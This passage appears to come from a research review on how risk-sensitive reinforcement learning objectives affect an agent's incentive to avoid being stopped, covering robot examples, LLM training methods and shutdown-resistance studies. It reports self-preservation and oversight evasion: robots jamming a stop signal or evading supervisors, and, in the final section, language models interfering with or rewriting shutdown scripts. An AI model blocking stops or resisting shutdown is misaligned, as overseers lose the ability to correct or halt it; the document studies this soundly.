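A robot can avoid stops by removing their cause, as when it learns to insert the peg properly. It can also block the stop, for instance by jamming the operator's signal. An intermediate option is to stay away from places or tasks where stops are likely, as the robot that refused the stairs did. Luo and colleagues describe an earlier navigation robot by Kahn and colleagues that predicts where its user will halt it and avoids those states. This is good driving if the user halts the robot before collisions, but the same method would teach it to avoid inspectors if the user halted it wherever they work.

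None of these experiments gave the learner a way to block a stop. An Atari player can't change the rule that ends the game, and the simulated robots can't switch off the fall detector. In the simulations by Wagener and colleagues and Luo and colleagues, the supervisor is a fixed rule outside the robot's control. The experiments show that learners reduce the causes of stops when doing so increases their reward, but not whether they would block stops instead if they could.

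Risk aversion can look entirely beneficial in an experiment that gives the agent no way to block the stop signal. Suppose the ten-step robot makes an error in one run out of ten, and a supervisor then stops it, so that it gets a return of 5 instead of 10. Working carefully prevents every error but lowers the return to 9. Accepting the stops gives an average return of 9.5 and a CVaR of 5 at α = 0.1, so the risk-neutral robot accepts them and the risk-averse robot works carefully. If the robots can also jam the stop signal for a penalty of 0.2, jamming gives a return of 9.8 in every run, and both robots choose it.

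If the reward includes the damage from errors that nobody stops, and that damage is 30, jamming has an average of 6.8 and a CVaR of −20.2. The risk-neutral robot then goes back to accepting stops, and the cautious one goes back to careful work. In the benchmarks, a fall or collision lowers the return because the designers put it into the reward or the termination rule. But in RLIF, the reward depends only on interventions. A robot that could disable the operator's controls would receive 0 at every step, the highest possible return, however badly it handled the peg.

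The theorem by Wagener and colleagues does not distinguish between the two kinds of avoidance either. It requires an action that does not trigger the supervisor, and an action that disables the supervisor could meet this requirement if the supervisor failed to override it.

A falling intervention rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose a robot makes errors in 100 out of 1,000 runs and its supervisor stops 90 of them. After training, the supervisor stops only 9 out of 1,000. The robot has improved if it now makes errors in 10 runs, but if it still makes errors in 100, it has learned to evade the supervisor. In the pen task, the success rate rose as interventions fell, which points to improvement. Removing the supervisor after training, as Wagener and colleagues did, also helps tell the two apart, because a robot that has only learned to evade stops will keep making errors.

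Random interventions would give a clearer test, because a robot cannot make them rarer by performing better. If the robot in RLIF's random condition had been able to disable the expert, a fall in the intervention rate would have been strong evidence that it was blocking interventions, provided that episodes did not also become shorter. The off-switch task gives the agent this option, but researchers have trained only risk-neutral learners on it.

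The guard maze could fill this gap with small changes. The guard could hold the learner in place for a while instead of charging a fee, and a lever could send the guard away. A learner that took the long route would be avoiding the place where stops happen, while one that pulled the lever would be blocking them. Varying the penalty for pulling the lever would measure how much reward each learner would give up to block a stop.

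### Tail objective or reward design

The learners in *CaT*, in *RLIF*, and in the work of Wagener and colleagues all maximised average return, so the reward and termination rules are enough to explain why they avoided violations and interventions. The lunar lander experiment by Pronovost and colleagues showed that an explicit penalty is not necessary.

These experiments also provide little evidence of how much more reward a learner would give up to avoid interruption under a tail objective. In RLIF the learner has no other reward to give up, so it benefits from any reduction in interventions, however risk-averse it is. *CaT* contains a trade-off, because the robot that refused the stairs gave up the reward it would have earned for following commands. A tail objective might make such refusals more common, but whether it did would depend on a detail of the software.

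Chane-Sane and colleagues describe their signal as a random termination with probability δ, but their code multiplies the rewards by 1 − δ. The two give the same average return but different CVaR, as do discounting and random termination. With a future reward of 100 and δ = 0.05, a CVaR learner with α = 0.1 would give up to 50 points to avoid the random termination, but only 5 to avoid the scaling.

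The speeding car and maze experiments show the effect of a tail objective, because the risk-averse learner gave up average return that the risk-neutral learner collected, but neither experiment involves a stop. In the tasks where a fall ends the episode, the penalty for leaning and the poor training of the closest risk-neutral learner could explain the results equally well. Researchers could isolate the effect of termination by removing the penalty for leaning and comparing falls recorded as terminations with falls recorded as truncations.

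A designer can also apply the tail objective only to harm. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a separate critic for costs and computes CVaR from the upper end of their distribution. If costs are never negative, stopping the episode early cannot increase their total, so it does not make this tail worse. Suppose the ten-step robot maximises average reward subject to a limit on the CVaR of its costs. If it stays within the limit with or without the supervisor, it gives up at most 0.5 of return to prevent the stops, as a risk-neutral learner would. If the stops also prevent costly accidents, the limit gives the robot a reason to keep the supervisor. This holds only if the designer does not count the interruption itself as a cost.

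## Evidence from language model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. Each action is a token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one response or one task that the model carries out as an agent. The reward usually comes at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer. A model interrupted before then gets no reward, whereas the ten-step robot kept the half of its reward it had already earned.

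### Responses that hit a length limit

Training software cuts off a response that reaches a maximum length. Many developers use GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. In the robot examples, value estimates filled in the reward missing after truncation. GRPO doesn't learn value estimates, so developers who use it have to handle the cutoff another way.

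*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and its university partners, tests three ways of handling responses cut off at the length limit. A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns −1. The default method counts a cut-off response as a failure, which can penalise sound reasoning merely for being long. The second leaves cut-off responses out of the update. The third subtracts a penalty that rises gradually from 0 at 16,384 tokens to 1 at the limit of 20,480, so a correct answer of 18,432 tokens earns 0.5.

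A 32-billion-parameter model trained with plain GRPO scored 30 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for school students. Leaving out cut-off responses raised the score to 36 per cent. Loosening a limit on how fast unlikely tokens can become more likely raised it to 38, and adding the gradual penalty raised it to 41. Giving every token equal weight in the update, so that long responses count for more, raised it to 42. Dropping questions that the model always or never answered correctly raised it to 50. Because each score includes the earlier changes, the results do not show whether the gradual penalty alone would work better than leaving out cut-off responses.

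Leaving a response out has nearly the same effect in GRPO as giving it the group's average reward, because a response with average reward does not change the model either. This is similar to the compensation schemes for interrupted robots, except that the response gets the average reward for the question instead of its value when it was cut off. Suppose a correct answer gets 1, a wrong answer gets −1, and the model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, so the average is −0.5. Running past the length limit is then better than finishing for a response heading for a wrong answer, and worse for one heading for a correct answer.

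That may partly explain a result in *Tricks or Traps?* (2025). Leaving cut-off responses out of training clearly helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens. When the limit was 20,000, it mainly removed unproductive responses, and the models wrote longer answers than those trained without it.

The same problem arises when agents use tools over many rounds. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) excludes a whole run from the update if it is too long or exceeds the permitted number of rounds. *LexiHorizon* (2026) trains search agents, which may keep rewording a query that doesn't work. If the text since the last reset reaches a set length before the agent gives a final answer, the software resets the run, up to a maximum number of times. The episode continues after a reset, so the agent can still earn its reward.

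If training counts a response cut off at the length limit as a failure, the model has an incentive to avoid the cut-off, even with an ordinary average-reward objective. The model can't change the limit, so it can avoid the cut-off only by finishing sooner. The cut-off depends on the length of the model's own text, not on anyone's decision to stop it. Length limits therefore resemble the falls that end a walking robot's episode more than a supervisor's stop button.

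### Objectives that emphasise bad or good outcomes

Several groups have replaced the average reward with a risk-sensitive objective. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for making chatbots helpful and harmless, maximises the average score from a model of human preferences, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original language model. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, adapted RLHF to CVaR by updating only on the lowest-scoring responses in each batch. They began with the full batch and gradually reduced it to the worst fraction α, following Greenberg and colleagues' remedy for blindness to success.

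Researchers trained GPT-2, a small older model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without insults. On the most negative review openings, the sentiment score averaged −0.44 with risk-averse RLHF, compared with −1.16 for ordinary RLHF and −2.61 without training. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.51 and 0.37, so the gap between the two RLHF methods is not much larger than the variation between runs. The two toxicity tasks showed smaller but more consistent gains. Fluency fell slightly, and it fell further as α went from 0.4 to 0.2.

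In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution without retraining. A second network learns the threshold c in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for each prompt and each α. On models of up to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable model nearly matched models trained for a single α each. Feeding α into the model's parameters controlled its caution more reliably than stating α in the prompt.

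Liu and colleagues compute CVaR over different responses to the same prompt, and they describe Chaudhary and colleagues' objective the same way. But Chaudhary and colleagues' algorithm draws a separate prompt for each response and takes the lowest scores in the whole batch. Suppose one prompt always leads to a reward of 1 and another always to 0. At α = 0.5, the CVaR of the pooled rewards is 0, and training concentrates on the second prompt. Computing CVaR for each prompt and averaging the two gives 0.5, and both prompts count equally.

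*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a tail objective to mathematics and programming. A single answer is either right or wrong, which gives little information about the tail, so the method adds up scores over bundles of five questions. Bundles in the lowest fifth of scores get extra weight, and those in the highest fifth do not affect the update. Across six hard mathematics tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 46.7 per cent, against 43.9 with DAPO and 40.4 with GRPO. Its largest lead over DAPO on a single test was on the 2024 AIME, where it scored 33.3 per cent against 26.6, a difference of two questions out of 30.

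Risk-seeking objectives do the opposite. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, use the entropic formula with the sign of β reversed:

(1/β) × ln E[ exp(βr) ]

where r is the reward for a response. As β grows, the value moves from the average reward towards the highest one. Suppose one of 16 answers is correct and earns 1, while the rest earn 0. Under the average objective, the correct answer enters the update with a weight of 0.94. At β = 4, its weight is 2.9. If instead 15 answers are correct, the weight against the one wrong answer shrinks from 0.94 to 0.25. Jiang and colleagues report that the method raised the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts, while single-attempt accuracy stayed the same or improved.

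The same objective would weaken the incentive to prevent a rare stop. In the ten-step example, where a supervisor halves the return in one run out of ten, a risk-seeking robot with β = 1 would give up only about 0.10 of return to prevent the stops, while a risk-neutral robot would give up 0.5.

Ren and colleagues also tested a risk-seeking version of their own objective. Training with it raised the score on a mathematics test from 52 to 54 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the risk-averse version, and the risk-seeking version's answers quickly lost variety. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, recommend risk-seeking because it encourages varied answers. The two results are compatible because the groups rank different things.

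| Method | What it ranks | What counts more |
|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues | Responses to a batch of prompts | The lowest scores |
| Liu and colleagues | Responses to the same prompt | The lowest scores, with adjustable α |
| Ren and colleagues | Total scores for bundles of questions | The lowest fifth; the highest fifth is ignored |
| Jiang and colleagues | Responses to the same question | The highest scores |

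When a bundle of questions gets a low score, the questions in it are usually hard, so risk-averse training over bundles focuses on hard questions. Risk-seeking training over the answers to a single question also focuses on hard questions, because correct answers to them are rare. The label "risk-averse" is therefore not enough to predict how a language model will respond to being interrupted.

### Risk over answers and risk of being stopped

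In Chaudhary and colleagues' framework, the next state is the text so far plus the token the model has just chosen, so for a given prompt the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. A model that always gave the highest-scoring response would get the same reward every time, and its CVaR would equal its average reward at every α. The same policy is therefore best for both average reward and CVaR, leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the original model. Optimizing CVaR changes how training moves toward that policy and which mistakes remain.

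A supervisor's stop adds randomness that the model cannot remove by choosing better words. No supervisor stopped the model in these experiments. In Chaudhary and colleagues' work, responses ended at a special token or at a limit of 32 or 48 tokens, and the scoring model rated whatever text had been produced. Such a limit does not necessarily lower the reward.

Long agent tasks are closer to the robot examples, because websites, tools and people can all behave unpredictably. Even in these tasks, a tail objective creates an extra incentive only if stops fall in the tail. Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 otherwise, and a supervisor stops 2 per cent of runs. The stopped runs would all have succeeded. If the agent fails in another 5 per cent of runs without being stopped, CVaR at level 0.1 is 0.3 with the stops and 0.5 without them. The agent would give up as much as 0.2 of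 reward in every run to prevent the stops, ten times what a risk-neutral agent would give up. If it instead fails in 30 per cent of runs without being stopped, CVaR is 0 with or without the stops, and it would give up nothing to prevent them.

Bundling runs can restore some of the incentive to avoid interruption for an agent that often fails. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and a supervisor stops 2 per cent of its successful runs. The stops lower the average score of a bundle of five runs by 0.05 and its CVaR at level 0.2 by 0.08, so CVaR gives them about 1.6 times as much weight as the average does. Without bundles, CVaR at this level would be 0 with or without the stops.

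### How models respond to shutdown

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, and found that some models sometimes act to prevent a shutdown that would keep them from finishing a task. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a more recent audit by the Beijing-based group Concordia AI found similar behaviour in DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek paid for the audit, which observed the behaviour in scripted tests without added guardrails, not in live use.

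OpenAI has disclosed a milder case involving an internal model working as a research assistant. According to the Chinese news report *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (IT之家, 2026), the model learned that a system update would shut it down and considered acting against this, but dropped the idea, left handover notes and warned the researcher about the interruption. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not classify this as misalignment, but said that a model preparing for shutdown could make other incidents more serious.

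The test results may instead reflect ambiguous instructions. The model is given a task to finish and told that it will be shut down, and it may not be clear which takes priority. In one version of the test, several models complied once the prompt stated plainly that accepting shutdown came first. In its written reasoning, one of these models often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle.

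Schlatter and colleagues' results partly support this explanation, since the strength and clarity of the instruction affected how often models resisted. But some models still interfered in up to 97 per cent of trials when explicitly told not to. Ambiguity could explain this only if the models interpreted the task as taking priority over that instruction.

Ordinary training could produce such a ranking without any risk aversion. If a model is rewarded only for completed tasks, it loses the whole reward when it is stopped, so maximising the average reward already favours finishing. A tail objective might strengthen this tendency, but the shutdown tests can't separate the two effects.

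None of these studies varied the risk objective used in training. Schlatter and colleagues compared finished models and different prompts, Concordia tested DeepSeek's model from the outside, and OpenAI's case is a single incident. The models differ in much more than their attitude to risk, so a difference in resistance between two of them would not show that risk aversion caused it. Comparing prompts on the same model would not show this either, because the training objective stays the same.

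Researchers could use Liu and colleagues' adjustable model to run the missing controlled test, varying α while keeping the model and the prompt the same. They would first have to train it on tasks that include random stops, because α currently controls only the risk of a bad response.
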